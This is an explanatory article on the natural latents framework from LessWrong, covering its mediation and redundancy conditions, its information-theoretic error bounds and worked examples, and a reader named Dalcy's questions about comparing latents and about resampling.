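# Dalcy's writing on natural latents and their mathematical conditions

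## What is a natural latent, and what has Dalcy written about it?

Natural latents are hidden variables in a model of the world that meet two mathematical conditions, mediation and redundancy. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who publish on the forum LessWrong, introduced them in December 2023 to help answer a question about concepts: if one mind describes the world with a certain variable, when must another mind's description contain the same information? Dalcy is a LessWrong writer who studied the framework in public. Dalcy's self-description on a 2024 LessWrong profile page was "aspiring alignment researcher with a keen interest in agent foundations". Agent foundations is the branch of AI safety research that seeks mathematical accounts of what agents are and how they model the world.

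Dalcy has written little about natural latents. In July 2024 Dalcy asked Wentworth some technical questions in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), the post that set out their framework and its mathematics, and Wentworth answered them. Dalcy wrote that the main theorems made sense, but added, "I find myself quite confused about some basic concepts". In February 2025 Dalcy took part in *Towards building blocks of ontologies* (2025), a dialogue led by Daniel C that covered natural latents among other topics. Dalcy has also written short notes on the related subjects of causal models, measures of shared information, and computational mechanics, a theory of how to build the smallest model that predicts a stream of data. No full post by Dalcy on natural latents has turned up, nor has any theorem or error bound of Dalcy's own.

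### Two models that make the same predictions

*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a LessWrong post of May 2024, gives an example in which Alice and Bob bet on the same numbers and always arrive at the same odds. Alice treats the numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network. Alice's model contains a quantity that nobody observes directly, the die's bias, but Bob's model may contain nothing that looks like a bias. Because their odds always match, no bet can settle whose inner workings are right. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this indeterminacy famous. However, babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be hard to explain if the variables in different people's models were unrelated.

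In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) restate the puzzle as a question about probability distributions. The observables X1, X2, … are variables whose joint distribution P[X] both agents accept. A latent, written Λ, is a further variable that an agent adds to explain them. P[X] is fixed, so the agent chooses only P[Λ|X], the probability of each value of Λ given the values of all the observables. For the die, this is the posterior distribution over the bias, given the rolls. Dalcy asked about this, and Wentworth replied that P[Λ|X] captures all the freedom in choosing a latent.

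Bob may now use any latent that accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

In one half of the argument, Bob could choose X1 itself as his latent, because once X1 is known, nothing more is needed to explain how X1 and X2 are related. He could also choose X2. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of X1 alone and also a function of X2 alone. For the other half, *Natural Latents: The Math* compares Bob's latent to a pipe. Information can get from X1 to X2 only through this pipe, so anything an observer can read off at both ends must have gone through it.

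The guarantee still holds when the latents satisfy the conditions with small errors. However, it doesn't cover small disagreements over P[X], as a participant in the discussion on the paper's LessWrong page acknowledged. This is a real restriction because two agents with different experience will rarely agree on P[X] exactly.

### The two conditions

Mediation is the condition that the observables are independent of one another given the latent. For two observables:

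P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ]

Redundancy is the condition that part of the observables already gives the information about the latent that all of them give:

P[Λ | X1, X2] = P[Λ | X1] and P[Λ | X1, X2] = P[Λ | X2]

The standard example is a gas at equilibrium. Let X1 and X2 be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and let Λ be its temperature and pressure. Λ can be estimated very precisely from either chunk, so redundancy holds to a close approximation. Once Λ is known, the state of one chunk gives almost no further information about the other, so mediation holds too.

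The two conditions constrain Λ in opposite directions. If Λ also includes the position of every particle in the first chunk, mediation still holds, but redundancy fails because those positions can't be recovered from the second chunk. If Λ is only a single bit recording whether the gas is above 50°C, either chunk is enough to determine it, but mediation fails because the chunks still share the rest of the temperature information. A natural latent therefore has to contain all the information the observables share and no other information about them.

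With three or more observables, "part of the observables" can mean two things. Under strong redundancy any single observable suffices, while under weak redundancy any set that leaves out just one observable suffices. With only two observables, the conditions are the same, because leaving one out leaves a single observable. Temperature meets the strong condition. The bias of a die meets only the weak one if each roll counts as an observable, because one roll gives almost no information about the bias, but any 999 rolls out of a thousand are enough to estimate it well. Wentworth and Lorell began with weak redundancy in 2023 and had moved to strong redundancy by *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a June 2024 post. Wentworth told Dalcy that strong redundancy had become the usual condition to look for.

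The formulas above also allow a latent to contain randomness unrelated to the variables it describes. In a June 2024 addendum to the 2023 post, Wentworth and Lorell list several natural latents for 1000 flips of a biased coin. One is the coin's bias. Another is the bias together with the amount of rain that falls in Honolulu on April 7, 2033. The rainfall has nothing to do with the flips, so including it doesn't affect mediation or redundancy. A latent that meets these two conditions but may contain such noise is called a stochastic natural latent.

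A natural latent is deterministic if each observable nearly fixes its value by itself. In the exact case, there are functions f1 and f2 with Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), so the latent contains no information beyond what is in the observables. Under this assumption, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a July 2024 post, has much shorter proofs and better error bounds, but loses some theoretical tools. The 2025 paper includes determinism in its definition of redundancy. In another version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth works with stochastic latents and uses the weaker condition that, given Bob's latent, Alice's should carry no further information about the observables.

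### Measuring the error in bits

Real examples meet the conditions only approximately, so the theory needs a way to say how approximately. It borrows three quantities from information theory.

The entropy of a variable, H(Y) = −Σ P[y] log₂ P[y], is the average number of bits needed to learn its value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Y|X) is the average entropy left in Y for someone who has seen X.

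The KL divergence between two distributions, D(P‖Q) = Σ P[x] log₂(P[x]/Q[x]), is the average number of extra bits needed to record draws from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero only when P and Q are the same.

Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It equals the KL divergence between the joint distribution P[X,Y] and the product P[X]·P[Y], which would be the joint distribution if X and Y were independent. I(X;Y|Z) is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z.

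Wentworth and Lorell take the true joint distribution, write down the version of it that would hold if a condition were exactly met, and use the KL divergence between the two as the approximation error. For mediation, the idealised version is P[Λ]·P[X1|Λ]·P[X2|Λ]. The factor P[Λ] cancels, leaving the average of log₂(P[X1,X2|Λ] / (P[X1|Λ]·P[X2|Λ])), and so

mediation error = I(X1; X2 | Λ).

For stochastic redundancy, the idealised version is P[X1]·P[X2|X1]·P[Λ|X1], in which X2 has no bearing on the latent beyond what X1 already supplies. After cancelling, the average of log₂(P[Λ|X1,X2] / P[Λ|X1]) remains:

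stochastic redundancy error = I(Λ; X2 | X1).

Deterministic redundancy asks that X1 settle the value of Λ outright, and the divergence reduces to the entropy that X1 leaves over:

deterministic redundancy error = H(Λ | X1).

Both redundancy errors also have versions with X1 and X2 swapped, and those must be small too. The stochastic and deterministic errors are related by H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2). The last term is the randomness that remains in the latent when every observable is known, so the deterministic error is always at least as large as the stochastic one. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, another LessWrong post, states mediation and redundancy in terms of conditional mutual information from the start, so readers don't need the diagrams that Wentworth and Lorell use for their proofs.

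For more than two observables, the mediation error becomes the total correlation given Λ, which is the sum of the observables' separate entropies given Λ minus their joint entropy given Λ. Dalcy had come across total correlation independently, and points out in a short comment on the profile page that several definitions of mutual information agree for two variables but differ for three or more, and that total correlation "seems to overcount a bit". For example, three perfect copies of one fair bit have only 1 bit in common, but their total correlation is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

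### A bit and two noisy copies

Let Λ be a fair bit, and let X1 and X2 be copies of it, each independently flipped with probability 1%. X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so the mediation error is exactly 0.

Someone who sees only X1 will guess Λ correctly 99% of the time. Their remaining uncertainty, which is the deterministic redundancy error, is 0.01·log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99·log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.08 bits. Someone who sees both copies still has about 0.02 bits of uncertainty, nearly all of it from the 2% of cases in which the copies disagree and so don't favor either value of Λ. The stochastic redundancy error is the information X2 adds about Λ once X1 is known, which is therefore about 0.06 bits.

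Other candidates for the latent do worse, as the table shows. Errors are in bits, and each redundancy error listed is the larger of a pair.

| Candidate latent | Mediation | Stochastic redundancy | Deterministic redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden bit Λ | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Λ plus an unrelated coin flip | 0 | 0.06 | 1.08 |
| The first copy, X1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A constant | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

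The unrelated coin flip corresponds to the rain in Honolulu. It adds one bit to the deterministic measure but doesn't affect the stochastic one.

No candidate can bring all the errors to zero here. An exact deterministic latent would need f1(X1) = f2(X2) with certainty. All four combinations of X1 and X2 can occur, so f1 and f2 would have to be the same constant, which would leave 0.86 bits of dependence unexplained. Exact stochastic latents are ruled out too because, as *Natural Latents: The Math* explains, a distribution in which nothing has probability zero can have an exact natural latent only if the observables are independent. Interesting cases are nearly always approximate, so the error bounds matter a great deal.

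Under the bound in the 2025 paper, a latent that mediates with error ε_med determines a latent that is redundant with error ε_red to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. Any exact mediator Bob uses therefore leaves at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit. If he uses X1, the actual uncertainty is 0.08 bits.

### Why a thousand rolls become two observables

Wentworth and Lorell's biased die example shows that the proven error bound grows with the number of observables. A die of unknown bias is rolled 1000 times, and each roll is an observable. The rolls are independent given the bias, which is mediation, and any 999 of them give about the same estimate of it, which is weak redundancy. The bias therefore appears to be a good natural latent, but with 1000 observables the bound is, in the paper's words, "quite poor".

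Treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another fixes this. Each block gives a decent estimate of the bias, so strong redundancy approximately holds, and the bound sums over only two observables. The blocks have to be long, however. Two single flips of a biased coin have no good natural latent, because one flip is far from enough to identify their shared bias.

Using the bias as the latent, rather than the tally of results, also matters. If the latent is instead the exact frequencies of the 1000 rolls, with each roll again an observable, both conditions fail. The rolls are far from independent given the latent, because anyone who knows the frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the missing roll with certainty. And 999 rolls alone aren't enough to determine the full tally. The frequencies and the bias are numerically almost the same, but the last few digits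 of the frequencies encode details of individual rolls. Drawing a bias from the posterior distribution adds a little noise, which removes those details.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate how good the approximation with blocks is for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, though they give no figure for the die. Carol flips the coin 1000 times and takes the median, which records only which side came up more often. She then flips it another 1000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The median is therefore very nearly redundant, but it is a poor mediator because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has the same median as one that lands heads 90% of the time.

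By a standard large-sample estimate, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median leaves about 2.9 of them unexplained. The bias leaves none unexplained, but its stochastic redundancy error is about half a bit by the same estimate. Longer batches do not reduce this error, because the second batch always doubles the data and so sharpens the estimate of the bias by the same factor. They do increase the shared information, so the error becomes a smaller fraction of it. The exact bias fails completely by the deterministic measure, because it is a real number with infinitely many digits and no finite run of flips can determine them all. This is why *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* says that the rolls determine the bias only "to reasonable precision".

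Two blocks are enough for the translation guarantee, but some results need a third. When Dalcy asked for a missing proof, Wentworth pointed to one such result, a theorem that requires strong redundancy over at least three observables.

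## How can two agents' latents be compared?

The guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's relates two variables from different models. In a comment on July 18, 2024, Dalcy asked how such variables can be compared. Each agent's model fixes how that agent's latent relates to the observables, but neither fixes how the two latents relate to each other. Three of Dalcy's questions concern this missing relation: what defines a latent, what "resampling" a latent does, and whether all latents share one probability space.

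### What defines a latent?

Dalcy had assumed that a latent is defined by whichever distributions appear in the factorization it must satisfy, so P[Λ] and P[X|Λ] could define it just as well as P[Λ|X]. When P[X] is fixed, only P[Λ|X] can be chosen, and Wentworth's reply distinguished that choice from how an agent writes down the model.

Once P[Λ|X] is chosen, the agent can store the model in any convenient form. With ten binary observables and a binary latent, full tables for P[X] and P[Λ|X] take 2047 numbers. If the latent mediates, the agent can instead store P[Λ] and the ten tables P[Xi|Λ], which hold the same information in 21 numbers.

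Those 21 numbers can't vary freely, because together they must still reproduce P[X]. In the example of the fair bit with two noisy copies, raising each copy's error rate from 1% to 2% makes the copies disagree about 4% of the time instead of 2%. An agent who does this is changing its prediction about the observables, not choosing a different latent.

### What does resampling a latent do?

The 2023 post includes a step that resamples Λ from P[Λ|X], independently of any other latent Λ′ the reader cares about. Dalcy asked which distributions go into this operation and which come out. Dalcy also objected that the mediation diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 doesn't contain Λ′, and asked what resampling could then change.

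The diagram restricts only how Λ relates to X. It leaves open how Λ relates to Λ′ once X is known, and this matters when latents contain randomness. Let S, A, B and R be independent fair bits, and let "xor" give 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Now take

X1 = (S, A), X2 = (S, B), Λ = (S, R), Λ′ = (S, R xor A).

The observables share only S. Each latent consists of S and one further bit, which is a fair coin flip whatever values the observables take. (R xor A is fair for either value of A because R is.) Both latents therefore satisfy mediation and redundancy exactly. According to the uniqueness theorem for stochastic latents, Λ should add no information about the observables once Λ′ is known. But here it adds a full bit, because someone who knows both latents can compare R with R xor A and work out A, a private detail of X1.

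The example is awkward because P[Λ|X] and P[Λ′|X] are the same distribution, the value of S followed by a fair coin. Alice and Bob have therefore chosen the same latent by Wentworth's definition, and the leak comes entirely from the correlation between their coins.

Resampling replaces Λ with a fresh copy Λ″ = (S, R″), where R″ is a new flip. The copy has the same joint distribution with X as the original, so it is still a natural latent. R″ is unrelated to R xor A, though, and the leak disappears. As for Dalcy's question about inputs and outputs, P[X], P[Λ|X] and P[Λ′|X] go in, and a full joint distribution comes out:

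P[X, Λ′, Λ″] = P[X] · P[Λ′|X] · P[Λ″|X].

### Whose joint distribution is it?

Dalcy also asked whether the theory assumes from the start that every possible latent sits in one probability space. Wentworth answered that it starts only from the three separate distributions above, which leave the joint distribution of the two latents "underdefined". Wentworth was also unsure whose distribution the joint one would be. One simple reading is that a single agent reasons about the observables, its own latent and the other agent's, perhaps to predict whether the two latents are isomorphic before trying to communicate. This agent needs P[Λ,Λ′|X], which nobody has specified, and resampling constructs it. Wentworth thought this was "still a bit fishy conceptually" and wasn't convinced it was the best approach. Dalcy found the reply very clarifying.

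Wentworth's doubt was reasonable, because the fresh copy is a different variable from the one Alice started with. If the randomness in her latent is correlated with the randomness in Bob's, a theorem about the copy doesn't apply to the original.

Wentworth and Lorell address this problem in "Under Which Model?", a section of the March 2025 version of their paper. Bob copies Alice's definition P[Λ|X] into his own model. They then assume that the two latents are independent given X, and call this the "pesky independent latents condition". Alice can always satisfy this condition by redrawing her latent with new random bits. Wentworth and Lorell later described it as an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in that version.

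Resampling also gives a weaker conclusion than one might want, because Bob can't determine R″ from anything he has, so Alice's latent is not a function of his. The two latents contain the same information about X, but they aren't isomorphic.

### The uniqueness theorem for deterministic latents

If each observable nearly fixes the latent, there is little room for such noise. Suppose that Λ′ mediates between X1 and X2 with error δ, and that H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε1 and H(Λ|X2) ≤ ε2. Then

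H(Λ|Λ′) ≤ δ + ε1 + ε2.

The proof takes a few lines. First split the uncertainty about Λ that remains given Λ′ into a part that X1 would remove and a part that it wouldn't:

H(Λ|Λ′) = I(Λ; X1 | Λ′) + H(Λ | X1, Λ′).

The last term is at most ε1, because knowing Λ′ as well as X1 can't raise the average uncertainty. For the other term, note that Λ and X2 together give at least as much information about X1 as Λ alone does:

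I(Λ; X1 | Λ′) ≤ I(Λ, X2; X1 | Λ′) = I(X1; X2 | Λ′) + I(Λ; X1 | X2, Λ′).

Here I(X1; X2 | Λ′) is the mediation error δ. The remaining term can't exceed the uncertainty about Λ given X2, which is at most ε2. Adding the three pieces gives the bound.

If Λ also mediates and Λ′ is also nearly determined by each observable, the same argument with Λ and Λ′ swapped bounds H(Λ′|Λ). Each latent is then nearly a function of the other, so they are approximately isomorphic.

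For the fair bit with two noisy copies, the bound is about 0.16 bits, as before. It now holds in both directions if Alice and Bob both use latents with the hidden bit's P[Λ|X]. The actual figure depends on how the two are correlated:

| Relation between the two latents, given X | How often they differ | H(Λ\|Λ′) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | never | 0 |
| Independent, as after resampling | 1% | 0.08 |
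| Different as often as possible | 2% | 0.14 |

The proof never uses the relation between the two latents given X, so the bound covers every row and the deterministic version avoids Dalcy's difficulty. In the exact case, Λ is a function of X1, so Bob can compute it from the observables within his own model, and only one joint distribution is possible. In the approximate case, several are possible, but the dependence between the latents that X doesn't account for, I(Λ; Λ′ | X), is at most H(Λ|X), which is at most the smaller of ε1 and ε2. The latent (S, R) doesn't qualify as deterministic, since X1 leaves one bit of uncertainty about R.

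*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* came out on July 21, 2024, three days after Dalcy's comment. Nothing suggests that the comment prompted it. Wentworth and Lorell had already proved isomorphism for nearly deterministic latents in their June 12 addendum, and the July post assumed determinism from the start to simplify the mathematics. That assumption meant giving up some tools, most notably the resampling construction. A theory restricted to deterministic latents is also less useful when the best available latent is noisy.

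### How tight are the bounds?

The 2023 post proves its two-observable theorem for stochastic latents. The theorem's bound is twice the sum of the mediation error, the redundancy error, and the error from any dependence between the two latents given X. The theorem also reaches only the weaker conclusion that one latent adds little information about X once the other is known.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* drops the independence condition and concludes that one latent nearly determines the other. Its main tool is a lemma that if X determines Y to within ε bits, then an extra copy of Y can be added as a child of X in any diagram, adding ε to the error. The proof attaches one copy of the latent to each observable, which adds the two redundancy errors to the mediation error, as in the bound above.

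The 2025 paper's bound, ε_med + 2ε_red, comes from the same argument but uses a single ε_red for both redundancy errors, so it is looser when the errors are unequal. For the median of Carol's first batch of coin flips, one redundancy error is zero and the other is 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell get a bound of about 0.12 bits from the general formula and leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 bits is enough. Keeping the two errors separate gives the 0.058-bit bound directly.

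For deterministic latents, the proof in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* is about as short as the one above, and it applies to any two non-overlapping groups of observables. For stochastic latents, the post still has to assume that the latents are independent given X. With two observables, the same kind of argument shows exactly where the assumption enters. If r1 and r2 are the stochastic redundancy errors of Λ, then

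I(Λ; X | Λ′) ≤ δ + r1 + r2 + 2·I(Λ; Λ′ | X).

Resampling makes the last term zero. In the xor example, the other terms are zero and the last term is 2 bits, which is enough to allow the 1-bit leak.

The number of observables matters less under strong redundancy because the deterministic theorem needs only two. An agent with many observables can therefore use whichever pair gives the smallest errors. The bounds that grow with the number of observables come from weak redundancy.

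None of these bounds can be made as small as one likes, because the errors themselves can't. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a LessWrong post of July 2026, derives an identity that holds for any latent and any pair of observables:

r1 + r2 = I(Λ; X) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ).

Therefore, when a latent mediates exactly, every bit it carries about the observables beyond what they share adds to its redundancy error. The exact mediator with the least redundancy error is the one that carries the least information about the observables. The information theorist Aaron Wyner studied this minimum in 1975, and the June 2026 post *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* applies his result to natural latents.

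For two noisy copies of a fair bit, the exact mediator that carries the least information about them is the hidden bit. In the 1% example, it carries 0.98 bits about the copies, but the copies share only 0.86 bits with each other, so the redundancy errors of any exact mediator must add up to at least 0.12 bits. The deterministic errors are at least as large, so no choice of exact mediator could bring the 0.16-bit bound below 0.12 bits.

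The errors have a similar lower bound when the two variables are normally distributed. As their correlation approaches 1, each redundancy error of the best exact mediator rises towards half a bit. Allowing some mediation error can lower the largest of the three errors, but not below about a fifth of a bit. The information the variables share grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, so these errors become a small fraction of it.

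### What if the agents only nearly agree?

Everything so far assumes that Alice and Bob agree on P[X]. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about two parts of the world, so Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else. But they have to divide the part they agree on into the same two observables.

In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a June 2024 post, Wentworth shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose X1 is a message of a million random bits sent over a cable, and X2 is the cable's output. If the cable works, X2 equals X1, and the natural latent is the whole message. If the cable is broken, X2 is a million unrelated random bits, and the natural latent is a constant. Alice is almost certain that the cable works, and assigns a probability of 1/2^50 to it being broken. Bob is almost certain that it is broken, and assigns a probability of 1/2^50 to it working.

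The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Alice's latent is the message and Bob's is a constant. Each is natural under its owner's distribution, with errors of about a billionth of a bit, but the two latents differ by a million bits. Making the message longer and the tiny probability smaller increases this difference while the errors stay negligible.

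One can fairly object that Alice and Bob aren't close to agreeing, since they hold opposite views about the cable and it would take odds of 2^50 to 1 to move either of them to the other's position. According to the post itself, the two distributions are intuitively very different. A commenter added that a short piece of evidence should sometimes overturn a whole way of describing a system, as when one decisive experiment settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. So the example gives little reason to expect unrelated concepts from two agents with similar experience. It does rule out a general theorem guaranteeing similar latents whenever disagreement, measured by KL divergence, is small compared with the information at stake.

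Some partial results still hold. In the cable example, Alice and Bob can instead use latents built by resampling the observables. These still differ by about a million bits in what they reveal about the message, but the agents now agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies. Wentworth proved a general bound of this kind a month later and called it "kinda mediocre", because it grows with the number of observables. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, from August 2024, shows that if a latent is robustly natural over a mixture of several distributions, it is also natural over each of them. This could help agents who disagree but can find such a latent for a mixture of their distributions.

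A reader of the 2025 paper pointed out that a fully robust theorem would be very useful. It would imply that if an AI system predicted some part of the world only slightly better than people do, its concepts for that part would approximately map onto human concepts. Wentworth replied that the theorems aren't always robust in this way, but that a version without probability distributions is.

That version appears in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a July 2024 post about how a customer and a bartender can mean the same drink by "one of those". It replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string. A string Λ mediates if Λ plus a separate remainder for each data point gives a nearly shortest description of the whole dataset. A string Λ′ is redundant if Λ′ plus a remainder gives a nearly shortest description of each data point alone.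 A short program can then compute Λ′ from Λ. Dalcy's question about a shared probability space doesn't arise, since the theorem compares two particular strings and needs no joint distribution.

The agents must still agree on some things, though. They must describe the same data points and use the same Turing machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. The reader objected to Wentworth about the first requirement, arguing that two agents who are certain to have seen the same data still need to agree.

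## Can a natural latent be computed from the observables, and has that been proved?

Dalcy's remaining questions of July 2024 were about how to get a natural latent, whereas the uniqueness theorem compares latents that two agents already have. The 2023 post contains two statements that seem to imply an agent can compute a natural latent from P[X] alone. The first is about latents in "standard form", a notation that Dalcy couldn't make sense of, and the second is the Universal Natural Latent Conjecture. Dalcy asked where to find a proof of the first, how it differed from the second, and whether either needed strong redundancy.

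### What does standard form mean?

Wentworth and Lorell write the standard form of a latent as

Λ* = (x ↦ P[X = x | Λ]).

The arrow means "maps to", so the expression in brackets is a function that takes values x of the observables and returns their probability given Λ. The notation defines a new random variable, each of whose values is a probability distribution over the observables. Dalcy wondered whether it converts P[Λ|X] into P[X|Λ], but it does not.

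Take the fair bit with two noisy copies, and let Λ consist of the hidden bit and an unrelated coin flip:

| Value of Λ | P[X = 00 \| Λ] | P[X = 01 \| Λ] | P[X = 10 \| Λ] | P[X = 11 \| Λ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, heads | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0, tails | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 1, heads | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |
| 1, tails | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

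The value of Λ* is the row of four probabilities for the current value of Λ. Λ has four values but only two different rows, so Λ* has two values and no longer includes the coin flip. Dalcy also asked which conditional distribution defines Λ*. The probability of a row given X is the sum of P[Λ|X] over the latent values that share that row.

Standard form also removes the leak in the xor example, because both latents, (S, R) and (S, R xor A), have the standard form S. But if the coin flip changed the probabilities of the copies by even one part in a billion, all four rows would differ, so none would merge and Λ* would keep the whole flip. Wentworth told Dalcy that standard form had largely fallen out of use and recommended ignoring it, without giving a reason.

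### How does the claim differ from the conjecture?

According to the first statement, a natural latent in standard form is approximately a deterministic function of X:

Λ*(X) ≈ ∏ᵢ (xᵢ′ ↦ P[Xᵢ = xᵢ′ | all the other observables]).

Wentworth didn't point to a proof of this in his reply, but the exact case can be proved in two steps. By mediation, the other observables give no more information about Xᵢ once Λ is known, so P[Xᵢ | Λ, others] = P[Xᵢ | Λ]. By weak redundancy, Λ gives no more information about Xᵢ once the others are known, so P[Xᵢ | Λ, others] = P[Xᵢ | others]. The two right-hand sides are equal, and multiplying over all the observables gives the formula. The proof doesn't need strong redundancy, and if mediation and weak redundancy hold with small errors, the two sides are close on average.

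X′ is one sample from the distribution on the right of the formula, drawn by resampling all the observables at once, each from its distribution given the others. The conjecture is that whenever an approximate natural latent exists, X′ is one. An agent who knows only P[X] could therefore construct a candidate latent, whereas the first statement describes a latent that someone already has.

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post proposed a counterexample: a hundred random numbers up to a million, rerolled until their sum leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by a million. X′ isn't a natural latent in this case. The reply was that no natural latent seems to exist there, so the conjecture doesn't apply.

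Dalcy asked whether *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* was relevant. Wentworth answered that it proves the conjecture under strong redundancy for three or more observables, and that the conjecture was still open without strong redundancy.

### Why resampling the observables works

Suppose X1, X2 and X3 are three blocks of 500 rolls of one biased die. To get X1′, we draw a bias from the posterior distribution given the 1000 rolls in X2 and X3, then simulate 500 new rolls with that bias. We get X2′ and X3′ the same way, drawing a new bias each time. Each original block contains information about the bias plus its own noise. Resampling replaces the noise and keeps the bias, so the bias should be nearly all that X′ and X have in common.

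The post proves two theorems about X′, using diagrams. In the first, the strong redundancy error of X′ limits its mediation error. The reason is easiest to see by splitting the information that X2 and X3 share with X1 and X′ together in two ways:

I(X2,X3; X1) + I(X2,X3; X′ | X1) = I(X2,X3; X′) + I(X2,X3; X1 | X′).

X1′ has the same joint distribution with X2 and X3 as X1 does, so it shares just as much information with them. X′ includes X1′, so I(X2,X3; X′) is at least I(X2,X3; X1). It follows that

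I(X2,X3; X1 | X′) ≤ I(X2,X3; X′ | X1).

The left side is the dependence between X1 and the other blocks that X′ does not explain, and the right side is a strong redundancy error of X′.

The second theorem is that if any latent Λ is natural under strong redundancy, X′ is strongly redundant with an error not much larger than Λ's. The post first shows that each observable approximately mediates between any two others. A single observable is then nearly enough to generate each part of X′, so leaving out one observable loses little information about X′, which makes X′ weakly redundant. Such redundant information has to pass through any mediator, so Λ mediates between X and X′. Finally, any one observable gives nearly all the information about Λ, and hence about X′.

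For three observables, there is a shorter argument that uses only mutual information. Let r be the largest strong redundancy error of Λ and m its mediation error. Then

I(X2; X3 | X1) ≤ I(Λ; X3 | X1) + I(X2; X3 | Λ, X1) ≤ r + m,

and the same holds for the observables in any other order. The strong redundancy error of X′ for someone who sees only X1 is at most the sum of the errors for X1′, X2′ and X3′. X2′ depends only on X1 and X3, so its error is I(X2; X3 | X1), which is at most r + m. The same goes for X3′. X1′ takes more work, because it depends on exactly the two observables that this person can't see:

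I(X1′; X2,X3 | X1) ≤ I(X2; X3 | X1) + I(X1′; X2 | X1,X3) + I(X1′; X3 | X1,X2).

X1′ is independent of X1 given X2 and X3, so the last two terms are at most I(X1; X2 | X3) and I(X1; X3 | X2). All three terms together are at most 3(r + m), which brings the total bound to 5(r + m).

Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams give a sum of the two errors with weights of 9 and 7, which they called "unaesthetic". Both proofs begin by letting one observable mediate between two others, so they need a third observable. The post left the case of two observables open.

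Wentworth and Lorell tried the method on 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. The strong redundancy error was 2.139 bits for the quantity itself and 2.131 bits for X′. The mediation error for X′ was 0.001 bits. By their bound, no latent for this system can have both errors below about 0.13 bits. The method is mainly useful for ruling out better latents in this way. In a reply under the post, one of the two expected that people studying a real AI model would more often find an internal signal by other means and then test it against the conditions.

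### Does a stochastic latent guarantee a deterministic one?

X′ is a random sample, so it may contain noise, but the cleanest uniqueness theorem is for deterministic latents. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a reward in *$500 Bounty Problem* for settling whether the existence of a good stochastic natural latent always implies that a nearly as good deterministic one exists.

When two observables, X1 and X2, have an exact natural latent, they also have a deterministic one, which can be computed from either observable. Their joint probability table splits into blocks. Each value of X1 or X2 belongs to a single block, and the two are independent within each block. The block's label is the deterministic natural latent, and a stochastic one is that label plus irrelevant noise.

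In the approximate case, the blocks overlap. For the fair bit with two noisy copies, the hidden bit's three stochastic errors add up to about 0.12 bits. The first copy, X1, is a deterministic latent whose errors add up to 0.14 bits, so requiring determinism adds only about 0.02 bits here. Alfred Harwood, a researcher who considered trying for the bounty, suggested a more general recipe. Suppose one of 32 coins, whose five-digit binary labels give their biases, is picked and tossed in two batches of 200. Either batch is enough to infer the first digit of the label fairly well but gives little information about the last, so one could keep the first digit and drop the noisy ones. However, every dropped digit may also have explained some dependence between the batches.

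Wentworth and Lorell published a proof on August 22, 2025, under the title *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They first resampled the latent from just one observable, so that one redundancy condition held exactly. They then considered latents that keep this property and for which no other error can be reduced without increasing another. If two values of such a latent can occur with the same value of that observable, they must imply the same distribution over the other observable. Merging them therefore increases no error, and once all such values are merged, the latent is a deterministic function of the observables.

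### The lemma that failed

The first step relied on a lemma that they had published a day earlier in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Suppose Λ meets both stochastic redundancy conditions to within ε, and Λ′ is drawn from P[Λ|X2] without using X1. Λ′ then meets one condition exactly, and the lemma was that it meets the other to within 9ε.

To prove this, Wentworth and Lorell replaced Λ with a constant most of the time, which shrinks all the errors in proportion. It therefore seemed enough to consider very small errors, for which they approximated KL divergence by a squared distance. Three steps, each of length at most √(ε/2), then gave a total error of 9ε. Jeremy Gillen, an early reader, was "kinda suspicious" of the shrinking trick.

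Gillen and Harwood found the mistake in October 2025, after working through the proof for about 20 hours. The squared-distance approximation requires the ratio of each outcome's probabilities under the two distributions to be close to 1. Shrinking both probabilities by the same factor reduces their difference but doesn't change their ratio. If an outcome has probability 0.4 under one distribution and 0.1 under the other, shrinking both by a factor of a thousand gives 0.0004 and 0.0001, and the ratio is still 4.

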